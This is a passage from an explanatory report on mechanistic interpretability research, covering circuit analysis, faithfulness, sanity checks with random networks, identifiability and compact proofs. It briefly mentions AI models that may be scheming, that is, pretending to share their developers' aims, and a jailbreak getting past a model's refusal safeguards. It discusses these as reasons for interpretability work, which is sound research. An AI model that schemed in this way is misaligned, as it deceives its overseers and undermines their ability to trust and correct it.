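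| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

For the right answer, a + b − c is 7, so every angle is a whole number of turns and all three cosines are 1. For any other answer, the three cosines add up to exactly −0.5. This is because seven points spaced evenly around a circle balance at its centre, so their cosines sum to zero. One point contributes 1, so the other six contribute −1. Those six form three pairs with equal cosines, and the three cosines are one from each pair, so they add up to half of that.

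The network for modulus 113 used only five of the 56 distinct frequencies, so the scores for wrong answers cancel less completely than they would with all 56, but a few frequencies are enough to distinguish the right answer. At frequency 14 alone, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the right answer, which scores 1. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990. The two scores add up to nearly zero for the wrong answer and 2 for the right one.

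### From a label to a mechanism

The evidence for this account came in stages, each ruling out something the previous one had left open. Nanda and colleagues plotted the activation of single neurons for every pair of inputs and saw regular, repeating patterns. A researcher could then label a neuron "periodic", which suggests a hypothesis, but people can see patterns in almost anything.

They then measured how well the pattern fitted. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a short formula made of sines and cosines at a single frequency accounted for more than 85% of the variation in activation. This correlation shows that the pattern is in the network but, as with a successful probe, the rest of the network might not use it.

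The experimenters closed that gap by intervening on the network's output. Removing any one of the five frequencies raised the loss considerably, removing any of the others did no harm, and removing everything except the five reduced the loss by 70%. So the network depends on these frequencies, and the remainder is mostly noise. But someone who stopped there might have concluded that the network has "frequency 14 neurons", like the "Donkey Kong transistors", without learning what those neurons are for.

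An account of a mechanism describes what its parts do for one another. Nanda and colleagues examined the weights that connect neurons to outputs and found that ten waves, a cosine and a sine at each of five frequencies, reproduced them with an error below 0.55%. They then checked what the neurons contribute to the output through each wave. For the cosine at frequency 14, the contribution was 44.6 times the product of the two cosines minus 43.6 times the product of the two sines. The trigonometric identity requires the two multipliers to be equal, and they nearly are. Finally, they replaced the activations of 433 neurons with the values their formulas predicted. The loss rose by only 3%, and the accuracy didn't change.

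This meets Craver's standard about as well as anything in the field. A table of all 12,769 sums would reproduce the model's behaviour, but it wouldn't predict what happens if someone deletes a frequency or changes a neuron.

The account also helped to explain grokking. Millière and Buckner use the case to show that interpretability can reveal how a network learns an algorithm as well as what the algorithm is. Because Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies the finished network used, they could measure its reliance on them throughout training. For roughly the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised its training examples. Between about 1,400 and 9,400, it gradually built the trigonometric method, but its results on unseen pairs remained poor. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, then removed the memorised answers, and results on unseen pairs suddenly improved. Networks trained without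 weight decay or a similar penalty did not grok. This is the sort of developmental explanation Saphra called for, but it gave no way to predict when the sudden improvement would happen.

Similar work on multiplication shows how much such an explanation depends on the analyst's tools. Earlier researchers had looked for waves in networks that multiply and found a jumble of every frequency, which suggested a less interpretable algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes the jumble to their use of a transform suited to addition. Every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3 modulo 7. For instance, 3 is 3¹ and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁴, which leaves 4 after division by 7. Multiplying the numbers therefore means adding their exponents. A transform based on the exponents reduces the jumble to a few clear frequencies. When researchers fail to find a simple mechanism, the reason can thus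 be that they have not yet used the right method of analysis.

Modular addition is a toy problem with an exact solution that mathematicians already understood, so it can't show that larger networks have equally tidy mechanisms. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis took a lot of manual work and that larger models use more and bigger circuits. Their result still rules out the strongest version of the objection, that inspecting a trained network can only describe it.

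### Explanations that are already in the network

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a general reason to expect results like this. They think trained networks contain implicit explanations of their own behaviour, which researchers can extract. A network that does well on inputs it has never seen must have learned regularities in its training data, and a shorter account can capture those regularities. They use the term "ur-explanation" for the ideal account of a network's behaviour in terms of the structures it has learned.

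Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend this view by adapting an argument that philosophers use for the truth of scientific theories. According to that argument, the success of physics would be a miracle if its theories were nowhere near true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network's success on new data would likewise be a miracle if its internal structure did not roughly correspond to something in the world. They also apply the argument to a researcher's account of the network. If the account correctly predicts the network's activations at layer after layer, it would be a remarkable coincidence for the account to be wrong.

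The argument is stronger for the researcher than for the network. A network could tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background and do well on new photographs, as long as wolves kept appearing in snow. Its success would show that it had found some regularity, but not the one people had in mind. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that a network may have memorised some answers or rely on faulty rules of thumb. Still, a researcher who discovered the reliance on snow would have learned why the network answered as it did.

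The idea of an explanation inside the network allows a stricter definition of faithfulness than usual. Suppose an explanation E predicts activations sᵢ at each layer i of a model, whose actual activations are xᵢ. E is explanatorily faithful, over some range of inputs, to the extent that the sᵢ match the xᵢ. Behavioural faithfulness requires only that E and the model give the same outputs. A one-line program that adds two numbers and returns the remainder after dividing by 113 is perfectly behaviourally faithful to Nanda's network, but it is not explanatorily faithful, because nothing in it corresponds to the angles the network uses. The difference matters in practice because networks can learn to add in different ways. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts earlier work in which different training settings led to qualitatively different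 mechanisms.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that Nanda's account is explanatorily faithful, but acknowledge that some other published explanations are less faithful layer by layer. However, the complete but useless description that Millière and Buckner warned about, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the "straightforward explanation", would match the activations perfectly. Faithfulness is therefore only one of the virtues an explanation needs. The explanation must also compress the computation into something people can understand.

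They borrow three tests from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for whether an activation represents a property. The activation must carry information about the property, the network must use that information, and it must be possible to make the activation misrepresent the property. The letters in the pond fail the second test because the pond does nothing with the word. The probe, the ablation and the swaps give reasonable evidence that the sentiment direction passes all three.

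### Four conditions for a mechanistic explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability as the study of model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable explanations. A model-level explanation concerns the network itself, not the product built around it. "The assistant got the sum right because it used a calculator" may be true, but it isn't a model-level explanation, because the network is only one part of the system it explains.

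An ontic explanation refers only to things that really exist. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of someone saying that a pen fell off a desk because the aether pushed it. This gives a cause and an effect, but it isn't an ontic explanation because there is no aether. Varma and colleagues explained grokking in 2023 by hypothesising that some circuits are more "efficient" than others. Ayonrinde and Jaburi see efficiency as a useful idea that may not refer to a real component of the network.

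A causal-mechanistic explanation gives every step from cause to effect. "The cube is heavy because it is made of tungsten" refers to real atoms but leaves out how they make it heavy. Appeals to a general law or a purpose also leave out steps. For example, "metal expands when heated" doesn't explain why a particular rod grew longer. A causal-mechanistic explanation would say that the rod's atoms vibrated harder and moved apart.

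Leavitt and Morcos wanted the whole field to meet the last condition, falsifiability. The claim "this neuron detects whatever its inputs have in common" is not falsifiable, because no input could conflict with it.

These conditions exclude much work that people call interpretability, such as probe results and neuron labels, which are not causal-mechanistic. Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not mean this as criticism, and they expect some of the excluded work to be useful. They also point out a drawback of the model-level condition. People deal with whole systems, in which a network may call tools, work through many steps or interact with other networks, so a perfect explanation of the network might not explain what the system does.

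### When a simple account is true of a complicated network

The clock account of modular addition uses a few angles to describe a network with hundreds of activations. Anyone who offers it as an explanation needs to say what makes it a true simplification. Atticus Geiger, Thomas Icard and Christopher Potts, who recorded the objections at the start of this report, give the most developed answer, causal abstraction, in *Causal Abstraction for Faithful Model Interpretation* (2023).

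The definition compares a network N with a simple causal model H that has only a few variables. A map τ translates the network's state into values for those variables. A second map ω pairs each intervention i on the network, from some agreed set, with an intervention ω(i) on the simple model. H is a causal abstraction of N if, for every input x and every intervention i in the set,

τ(Nᵢ(x)) = H_ω(i)(τ(x))

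On the left, the experimenter intervenes on the network, runs it, and then translates the result into the simple model's terms. On the right, the experimenter first translates the input and then intervenes on the simple model. Both procedures must give the same result.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher thinks it adds the first two, then the third. The simple model has an intermediate variable for the sum of the first two, and τ reads its value from a particular group of activations. To test this, the researcher runs the network on 4, 5 and 0, copies that group of activations, and inserts it into a run on 1, 2 and 3. The simple model predicts 9 + 3 = 12. If the activations held the sum of the last two numbers instead, the network would output 1 + 5 = 6. The network's ordinary outputs would be correct in either case, so only the intervention could reveal the researcher's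 mistake.

In practice the two sides rarely agree exactly, so researchers try many such swaps and report how often the prediction holds. The result also depends on which translations the researchers choose to allow, and this limits what the test can prove.

A detailed model and a coarse one can both satisfy the definition. If the network always adds correctly, a model that contains only the three inputs and their total is also a causal abstraction of it. That model is true, but it can't be used to predict what would happen if someone changed an activation in the middle of the network. This fits Woodward's view that explanations come in degrees, and it means that being "merely descriptive" is also a matter of degree.

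### The case for full understanding

If an explanation can always go deeper, researchers have to decide how deep to go. In December 2025, when some other interpretability researchers had turned to more pragmatic goals, Leo Gao of OpenAI argued in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* for trying to fully understand how neural networks work.

Gao compares partial methods to finding a bug by having a program print messages as it runs. Each message gives the programmer a little information, and together they can be misleading. A debugger shows the program's state directly, and programmers who start using one often discover that some of their assumptions were false. He thinks this matters most when competing hypotheses predict the same behaviour, as when a model may be scheming, which means pretending to share its developers' aims. He also expects future AI systems to look very different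 from today's. A safety method that works for unknown reasons could stop working at any time, and someone who understands why it works has a better chance of foreseeing the failure.

The results behind his optimism come from *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), by Gao and colleagues. They trained transformers in which most weights are zero, so that each part connects to few others. They then removed everything they could without spoiling the model's performance on a simple task. The remaining circuits were on average about 16 times smaller than those obtained in the same way from ordinary models with similar prediction error. Deleting only the circuit severely reduced performance on the task. The circuits were therefore both sufficient and necessary for their tasks.

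Gao compares his team's circuits with a well-known circuit that researchers found in the smallest GPT-2 in 2022. The 2022 circuit, which picks out the right name to end a sentence, contains more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels, and doesn't cover the model's neurons. Gao reports that his team can explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and that a person can often fully understand such a circuit in a day.

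The comparison favours the new method because Gao's team built models to be easy to interpret, while the earlier researchers studied an existing model. Gao admits this but guesses that the approach will extend to existing models. His team has trained "bridges", which translate between the activations of a sparse model and those of an ordinary one. He also says that neurons and connections picked at random from the sparse models are much harder to interpret than those in the circuits he presents. The method itself can't scale to the most advanced models, and he is aiming for an interpretable version of GPT-1, a model from 2018.

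Simplicity doesn't guarantee faithfulness either. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) cites a post from the same year titled *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*. Gao says that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise. He takes this to mean that the field has a clear way to measure progress, but it also means that full understanding is still a long way off.

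### Whether anyone could hold all the detail

A commenter on Gao's post doubts that a person could fully understand an AI system, even in principle, if that means being able to answer any question about it. The commenter argues that reality is very detailed, that AI systems inherit much of this detail, and that no human could hold it all in mind.

A defender of Gao might lower the standard, so that the person answers only one question at a time and can look up the relevant detail. The commenter thinks this is unattainable too. To be certain of one answer, the person must rule out any hidden structure elsewhere in the network that would make it wrong, and that requires examining the whole network. A defender could settle for answers that are very probably right. But networks have features that make this hard in practice, such as self-repair, in which other parts compensate when an experimenter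 removes one. The commenter adds that a defender who settles for this is no longer proposing anything more ambitious than the pragmatists are.

The objection counts against complete understanding of a large model, but the case that interpretability explains behaviour doesn't depend on complete understanding. Biologists can explain how a nerve cell passes on a signal without holding every detail of the cell in mind. Ayonrinde and Jaburi similarly argue that how precise an explanation should be depends on its purpose, so someone who wants to steer a model may need less precision than someone who wants a guarantee about its safety. The commenter's point about hidden structure is a serious problem for anyone who wants that guarantee.

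Ayonrinde and Jaburi also acknowledge that Gao's programme requires an assumption they call explanatory optimism, which is that humans can understand all, or at least most, of what is important in the behaviour of such a system. They present it as a conjecture and do not argue for it. Another commenter, a mathematician, describes a possible outcome between success and failure, in which researchers find a mechanistic explanation for every small region of a model's possible inputs but no single explanation covers them all.

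## How to tell a true explanation from one that only fits

An explanation of a network can name its parts, put its steps in order and predict its outputs correctly, and still be false. Researchers know of two main ways this happens. Some methods produce a plausible explanation even for a network that has learned nothing. Sometimes several conflicting explanations pass the same tests, so nobody has a good reason to believe one over the others.

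### Looking for explanations in random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and analysed the scans with the standard methods of the time. The analysis picked out spots in the salmon's brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotional content of the photographs. A scan covers so many spots that a few will match any pattern by chance, and the analysis did not correct for this.

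In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues ran a similar demonstration on BERT, an older language model. They replaced its weights with random numbers and fed it 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews. Some components of the activations correlated with whether the review was favourable, and a probe trained on the activations did better than guessing. The usual statistical correction would probably remove the correlations, but the probe's success is harder to dismiss. It happens because a random network still turns each word into its own consistent list of numbers, so a probe can learn from the labels alone which lists go with favourable reviews.

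In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues ran this kind of check on a trained image network by randomising its weights layer by layer, starting from the output. Some popular saliency maps hardly changed, although the network could no longer recognise anything. Those maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which highlights outlines without using a trained network. Other kinds of map did change, so they passed the check.

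In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks for probes. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and trained a probe to predict it. The network can't have learned these labels, so any success shows how much the probe can memorise by itself. Hewitt and Liang subtracted the score on the control task from the score on the real one and called the difference selectivity. More flexible probes could match simple ones on the real task while doing far better on the control task, which made their success on the real task less informative about the network.

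Méloux and colleagues want researchers to turn such checks into a routine statistical test. The null hypothesis is that a network with random weights would give an equally good result. To test it, a researcher applies the same method to B random networks and computes

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well as the real one) / (B + 1)

If none of 100 random networks does as well, p is 1/101, or about 0.01.

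They tried this on three probes. For sentiment, they used 1,000 film-review sentences and 100 random versions of BERT. Every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random versions. The gap did widen in the later layers. For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random networks. The last probe used Pythia-160m to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The model's word embeddings, the lists of numbers it starts with for each word, explained about 45% of the variation in location. Adding random layers on top of them reduced this to about 38%, and the final layers of the trained model did clearly better than the random ones.

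The sentiment result means that this probe can't show that BERT represents sentiment, though BERT may still do so. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues had better evidence for their sentiment direction, because swapping it reversed the model's own classifications, and a random network has no sensible classifications to reverse. A fully random network is also a weak comparison, because a method that beats it has detected some effect of training, but perhaps not the one the researcher describes. For more specific claims, Méloux and colleagues suggest closer comparisons, such as a network with only one block of layers randomised, or a checkpoint from partway through training. Several of these take no more compute than running the model once.

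### Sparse autoencoders that do well on nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the same check to sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on several randomised versions of each. Another language model then labelled 100 features per SAE and used each label to guess which highlighted words had really activated the feature.

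In many settings, the labels worked about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones. The gap between them was wider in the smallest models. Scores fell to chance only in a version where each word received new random numbers every time it appeared, so nothing in the network's input showed that two words were the same.

One feature from an untrained model shows how a random network can score so well. It was active on the word "trainers" in texts about tennis coaches, medical training equipment and Asics shoes. Because the feature follows the word regardless of its meaning, a label that mentions the word will predict its activity accurately. Heap and colleagues measured how many different words activated each feature. In the trained model, features in later layers were active on a wider range of words, while most features in the random versions were still active on only one or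 a few. Only the trained model had features that were active on many different words and still matched their labels well. Heap and colleagues conclude only that the SAEs found something training had put there, and that the standard scores didn't reveal it.

Their result may also weaken one of Goodfire's tests of its neuron labels. The judge model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage, but labels for single words might score about as well in a random network. The test in which descriptions repaired the damage from switching a neuron off doesn't have this problem, because a random network has no performance to damage.

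Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised part of the SAE instead. In one version, they fixed the dictionary of directions at random values, so the SAE could learn only when to use each one. In another, they randomly fixed the patterns that activate each direction. In the third, each direction could move during training, but its cosine similarity to its random starting point had to stay at least 0.8. On activations from Gemma-2-2B, these versions did almost as well as ordinary SAEs. They scored 0.87 for how well labels matched features, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs. They scored 0.69 compared with 0.72 for finding known concepts with a few features, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 for making targeted edits to the model's knowledge.

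The third version is less random than it sounds, because it can still learn a good deal. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to an unrelated target, whereas two random directions in a space of this size typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The versions with fully fixed parts are the cleaner comparison, and Korznikov and colleagues report that they remained competitive too.

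They also built artificial data from known directions. Each data point was the sum of about 20 of 3,200 directions in a 100-dimensional space. When every direction was equally common, three of the four SAE designs accounted for about 67% of the variation in the data, which researchers would normally consider a fairly good result, but one of those three had found only 3 of the 3,200 directions. The fourth design, which strictly limits how many entries can be active at once, found 99.9% of them. When some directions were much rarer than others, as features in real text seem to be, the best design found 43% and the rest found between 7% and 9%, nearly all of them the most common ones. An SAE can recover the true directions under good conditions, but researchers can't tell from its reconstruction score whether it has.

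### Forty-five thousand explanations of six neurons

The other problem arises even when a network has learned its task perfectly. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the available data leave only one possible value for it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether explanations are identifiable in this sense, using a network small enough to check nearly every candidate explanation.

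The network computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Simple logic gates can do this in several ways. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is. These are different algorithms because they compute different intermediate values to reach the same answer.

Méloux and colleagues tested the sub-networks of a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, and found 85 that compute XOR perfectly on their own. They found about 536 ways to interpret each sub-network's neurons as logic gates, or more than 45,000 in total. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons whose behaviour matched either one exactly when activations were swapped between inputs. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. As the hidden layers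 grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000.

Part of this ambiguity comes from describing neurons only as logic gates. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one input is 1, and 1 when both are. A researcher who counts anything above 0.3 as "on" will call it an OR gate, and one who sets the threshold at 0.7 will call it an AND gate. Neither is really right, because the neuron averages its inputs. If researchers could describe it that way, the two interpretations would no longer compete.

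XOR also puts unusually few constraints on an explanation, since the network has only four possible inputs and a yes-or-no output. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates. The network for addition modulo 113 has 113 possible outputs for each of 12,769 pairs of numbers, so many more cases could show that an explanation is false. But the last few layers of a larger network, which distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, contained 3,209 perfect circuits. Those layers were tiny and also produced a single yes-or-no output, so this result doesn't settle what happens in a language model. Méloux and colleagues accept that their networks are toys, but argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in larger ones should show why.

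### Two routes to one answer

A network may also allow several explanations because it does the same thing in several ways. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the simplest case. An input X is 0 or 1. Two parts, A and B, each copy it, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1. A researcher who switches off B finds that A alone gives the right output, and may report A as the circuit. A colleague who switches off A will report B. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help them choose, because the two are equally simple.

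A different experiment does help. If someone forces A to be 1 while the input is 0, the output becomes 1, but the colleague, who thinks that only B matters, would have predicted 0. Forcing B to be 1 refutes the first researcher in the same way, which leaves only the account that includes both parts. So two explanations may fit equally well because nobody has yet run the experiment that would separate them. The right experiment is obvious in this example, but Méloux and colleagues say that finding it in a large network with many overlapping routes is an unsolved problem.

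### When the translation is too powerful

Causal abstraction, which tests an explanation by mapping a network's activations to the variables of a simpler causal model, has a related weakness. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, any neural network can be mapped to any algorithm if the mapping can be arbitrarily complex.

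Suppose a network adds three numbers, and its activations differ for every input. A complicated enough translation could work out the three numbers from the activations and then compute whatever the algorithm needs, such as the sum of the last two. The researcher would find this sum "in" the network even if the network never computes it, because the translation computes it. Hewitt and Liang had seen the same thing with probes flexible enough to do the task themselves.

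Most researchers avoid this by allowing only linear translations, which look for a variable along certain directions in activation space. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this restriction, which depends on a separate hypothesis that networks represent features as directions. If a network stores a variable nonlinearly, a linear translation may miss it. But if researchers keep allowing more complicated translations until they find the variable, they will eventually find it in any network. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose a stopping point.

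A match between a network and a proposed algorithm is limited evidence that the network uses that algorithm. To check whether the match is informative, a researcher can try the same class of translations between the two on a random network, or on an algorithm that the network clearly doesn't use. If these controls match just as well, the original match was uninformative. If they fail, the original match tells us something about the network, provided we accept what that class of translations assumes about how networks store information.

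### Rival accounts of group multiplication

Rival explanations have also arisen in studies that weren't designed to produce them. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) opens with two teams that studied networks trained on the same task and published contradictory accounts.

The network's task is to multiply two elements of a group, which is a kind of mathematical structure. The shuffles of five cards, for example, form a group with 120 elements. Multiplying two shuffles means doing one after the other, and the network must output the single shuffle that would have the same effect. There are 14,400 possible pairs of shuffles.

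Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda argued in 2023 that such networks represent each shuffle as a matrix, a grid of numbers, and multiply the matrices. This extends the account of modular addition, in which the network turns numbers into angles and combines them. In 2024, Dashiell Stander and colleagues reported that their networks relied on subgroups instead, with neurons responding to sets of related shuffles called cosets. One coset, for example, contains all the shuffles that move the top card to third place. Both teams supported their accounts with evidence from the weights and from interventions.

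The mathematics helps explain how both accounts could find support. The simplest matrix for a shuffle of five cards is a five-by-five grid of 0s and 1s. Each entry records whether a particular card moves to a particular place, which is the same information as whether the shuffle belongs to a particular coset. Evidence that a network tracks these entries can therefore easily look like evidence that it tracks cosets, and vice versa, even though the two accounts disagree about what the network does next.

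Later in 2024, Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi and colleagues examined these networks again and gave a fuller account that drew on both of the earlier ones. They noticed a symmetry that neither earlier account had made central. Applying an extra shuffle to one of the inputs rearranges the network's scores for the possible answers in the corresponding way, at least approximately. They used proofs to show that their account was better.

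### Proofs that depend on understanding

Jason Gross and colleagues had introduced the method earlier that year, in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. The aim is to prove that a network gives the right answer on at least a certain share of its inputs. Running the network on every input would prove this without any understanding of how it works, but would take a long time. A network that picks the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63 has about 16.8 million possible inputs.

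Knowing how the network works can shorten the proof. If the explanation is that the network pays most attention to the largest number and copies it to the output, one can check the weights to see whether a larger number always gets enough extra attention over a smaller one. This requires checking only a few thousand pairs instead of every set of four. If the explanation is wrong, the check fails or guarantees very little. The length of the proof measures how much the explanation compresses the network, and the strength of the guarantee measures how closely the explanation matches what the network does.

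Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on 151 small transformers trained to find the largest number. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful accounts gave better guarantees. The main obstacle was the small, patternless errors in each step of a real network. A proof must cover the worst case for each error, so the guarantee weakens as the errors add up.

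Wu, Jaburi and colleagues turned their account of group multiplication into a proof of this kind. For shuffles of five cards, the proof ran about three times as fast as checking every pair, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained. They could not get any useful guarantee from the two earlier accounts alone.

That is progress on the dispute, because it compares the accounts by a standard that doesn't depend on taste. But the guarantee failed for more than half of the networks, either because the account doesn't fit them or because the proof was too loose to show that it does. The earlier accounts didn't yield a proof, so they were incomplete for this purpose, though much of what they said may still be true. And a threefold saving on a task with 14,400 inputs is far from a guarantee about a language model, which has too many possible inputs to list and no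 clear definition of a correct output.

### Explanatory virtues

Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw on four accounts of explanation in the philosophy of science to list "explanatory virtues", qualities that make an explanation more likely to be true, and they define most of them mathematically. They think compact proofs are promising because these proofs reward several of the virtues at once. Jaburi helped write the paper on group multiplication, so this isn't an independent endorsement, but the framework doesn't depend on it.

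Accuracy is the probability that an explanation gives to the data it was built to fit, and fruitfulness is the probability it gives to data that nobody had before the explanation existed. Co-explanation is the extra credit an explanation gets for linking observations. Suppose that, under one explanation, two neurons are always both on or both off, with equal probability. Each neuron is then on half of the time. If the neurons were unrelated, the probability that both are on would be a quarter, but under this explanation it is a half. An explanation that describes the neurons one at a time gets no extra credit because it doesn't link them.

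Another virtue comes from the physicist David Deutsch, who thinks good explanations are hard to vary. Ayonrinde and Jaburi express this as

hv(E) = log(accuracy of E) − complexity of E

An explanation is hard to vary if no small change to it would raise this value. A neuron label such as "pointed objects, and also pool tables, and also anything from Italy" does badly because somebody has added a clause for every example that didn't fit. Each clause improves the fit but adds complexity.

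The virtues are less decisive than the formulas suggest. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give three measures of simplicity: the number of things an explanation mentions, the length of its description, and the length of the shortest program that could generate it. These measures can rank the same explanations differently, and no general procedure can compute the third. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity was not enough to single out one explanation of the XOR network, and they ask whether anyone should reject a completely different account because it uses one more neuron. When two routes are identical, simplicity gives no basis for choosing between them. Fruitfulness is more useful because it credits an account for predictions that could have turned out false. Researchers can apply it only where the rival accounts predict different things, so they still need to look for better experiments.

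### Matching the claim to the evidence

A false explanation often starts with a true finding that someone overstates. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this in *Position*, a paper on causality in interpretability, by using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal claims. Their example is a model that refuses harmful requests.

The lowest rung of Judea Pearl's ladder of causation is association. If a probe can predict from a layer's activations whether the model will refuse, information about refusal is available at that layer. This doesn't show that the layer causes the refusal, because something earlier in the network might affect both the activations and the refusal. The middle rung is intervention. If changing the activations makes the model refuse more often, that change affects refusal on the prompts tested. It doesn't follow that the researchers have found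 the only mechanism for refusal, or that the change would work against a new jailbreak. The top rung is the counterfactual, which concerns a single case, such as what change inside the model would have made it refuse a prompt that got past its safeguards.

Joshi and colleagues argue that interpretability papers often make claims from a higher rung than their evidence reaches, and they give these examples.

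| Method | Claim that people want to make | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | The features are the one correct set of concepts | A few dictionary entries at a time can reconstruct the activations |
| Automatic labels | The feature stands for the concept in its label | The label predicts when the feature is active on new text |
| Circuit discovery | The circuit is a key cause of the behaviour | Removing the circuit changes the behaviour on the prompts tested |

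Joshi and colleagues also say that counterfactual claims remain largely unverifiable without controlled data. This seems too pessimistic about one kind of counterfactual. A researcher can run the same prompt again with one activation changed and see what would have happened, whereas a doctor can't rerun a patient's illness with a different treatment. It is harder to know what the change meant. If every favourable review in the data is about a comedy and every hostile one is about a horror film, a direction that separates them might represent sentiment, genre or a mixture, and changing it won't show which. Joshi and colleagues want researchers to report all the explanations that are consistent with the evidence, and to say what further data would distinguish them.

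The ladder helps catch exaggerated claims, but an explanation on a higher rung can still be false. Jonas and Kording's "Donkey Kong transistors" were a middle-rung finding because removing them stopped the game, but the name misdescribed what they do. The ladder has no rung between showing that a part matters and showing what it does.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that researchers treat their choice of what to study, such as neurons or circuits, as a hypothesis. They should then show that the network uses the information they have found, establish what each part does with it, work out how the parts depend on one another, and check which features of the explanation still hold under other conditions. At every stage, they should ask how much the result depends on how they measured it.

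Hu and colleagues support these principles with cases from neuroscience. When experimenters temporarily silenced one region in the brains of zebra finches, the birds' singing broke down at once, which made the region look essential. But when they destroyed the region permanently, the birds recovered their song. The sudden silencing had disrupted other regions that produce the song. The opposite error can occur in artificial neural networks, where self-repair can make a missing attention head look less important than it is.

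A study of mice shows how to solve the two-route problem by choosing interventions for which the rival accounts predict different results. Before a planned movement, both halves of a brain region show preparatory activity. When experimenters briefly silenced one half, its activity soon returned to the normal pattern, but when they silenced both, the activity did not recover in time. It took both experiments to show that each half can maintain the plan and restore it in the other.

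Hu and colleagues report no experiments of their own. Their principles are closer to a checklist than to a test, because they don't specify how much evidence is enough at each stage. Still, the best work in the field already follows roughly this order, including Nanda, Chan and colleagues' study of their addition network.

### Whether a true explanation has to be the only one

If several explanations survive every available test, a critic may say that none of them explains anything. Realists and pluralists about explanation answer differently.

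A realist thinks that a network implements a particular algorithm and that an explanation is true only if it describes that algorithm. On this view, if rival explanations fit equally well, at most one is right, and nobody knows which. Méloux and colleagues point out that realists can keep their position but need evidence that singles out the true algorithm, so they have the most reason to worry about identifiability.

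A pluralist thinks that different explanations can be good for different purposes. Physicists can describe a swinging pendulum with Lagrange's equations or Hamilton's. The two treat different quantities as fundamental but make identical predictions, and few physicists think this stops either from explaining the swing. In interpretability, Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues warned in 2023 that some interventions may work by activating pathways that the network doesn't normally use. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in part that the resulting explanations still let people predict and control the model. Méloux and colleagues think that stating the purpose of an explanation resolves this disagreement.

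A pluralist can agree with a realist that a given explanation of a network is wrong. Once researchers have said which behaviour they want to explain, what form the explanation may take and how they will measure its errors, the network determines which explanations do best.

How much the ambiguity matters also depends on its source. Two accounts at different levels of detail can both be true. If a network has two routes to an answer, an account that mentions only one is incomplete. If two accounts predict different results for some intervention, researchers can run it, because they can change any part of a network. The only accounts left would be those that predict the same result for every possible intervention, like the two descriptions of the pendulum. By Woodward's standard, on which an explanation shows what would have happened if things had been different, they would explain the behaviour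 equally well.

Researchers have rarely run enough interventions to know which of these situations they are in. The difference can matter to an engineer who wants to remove a dangerous behaviour. Even with a well-tested account of one route to that behaviour, the engineer may delete the route and find that the model still behaves the same way.

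## Interpretability judged as engineering

An engineer who has to remove a dangerous behaviour from a model wants to know whether studying the model's internals helps to fix the problem, and whether an easier method would have worked as well. The engineer may not care whether an explanation of the behaviour is the only one possible. Several interpretability researchers think their field should be judged by the engineer's standard.

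### Casper's three tests

In 2023, the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper published a series of posts on interpretability from an engineer's point of view. He thought that most of the research was not very productive and that engineers working on real problems rarely used its tools. He suspected that the biggest obstacle was poor evaluation. Researchers often judged a method by whether its output looked right to them, or by a weak, improvised test. Casper wanted them to test methods on tasks that matter in engineering, and he named three.

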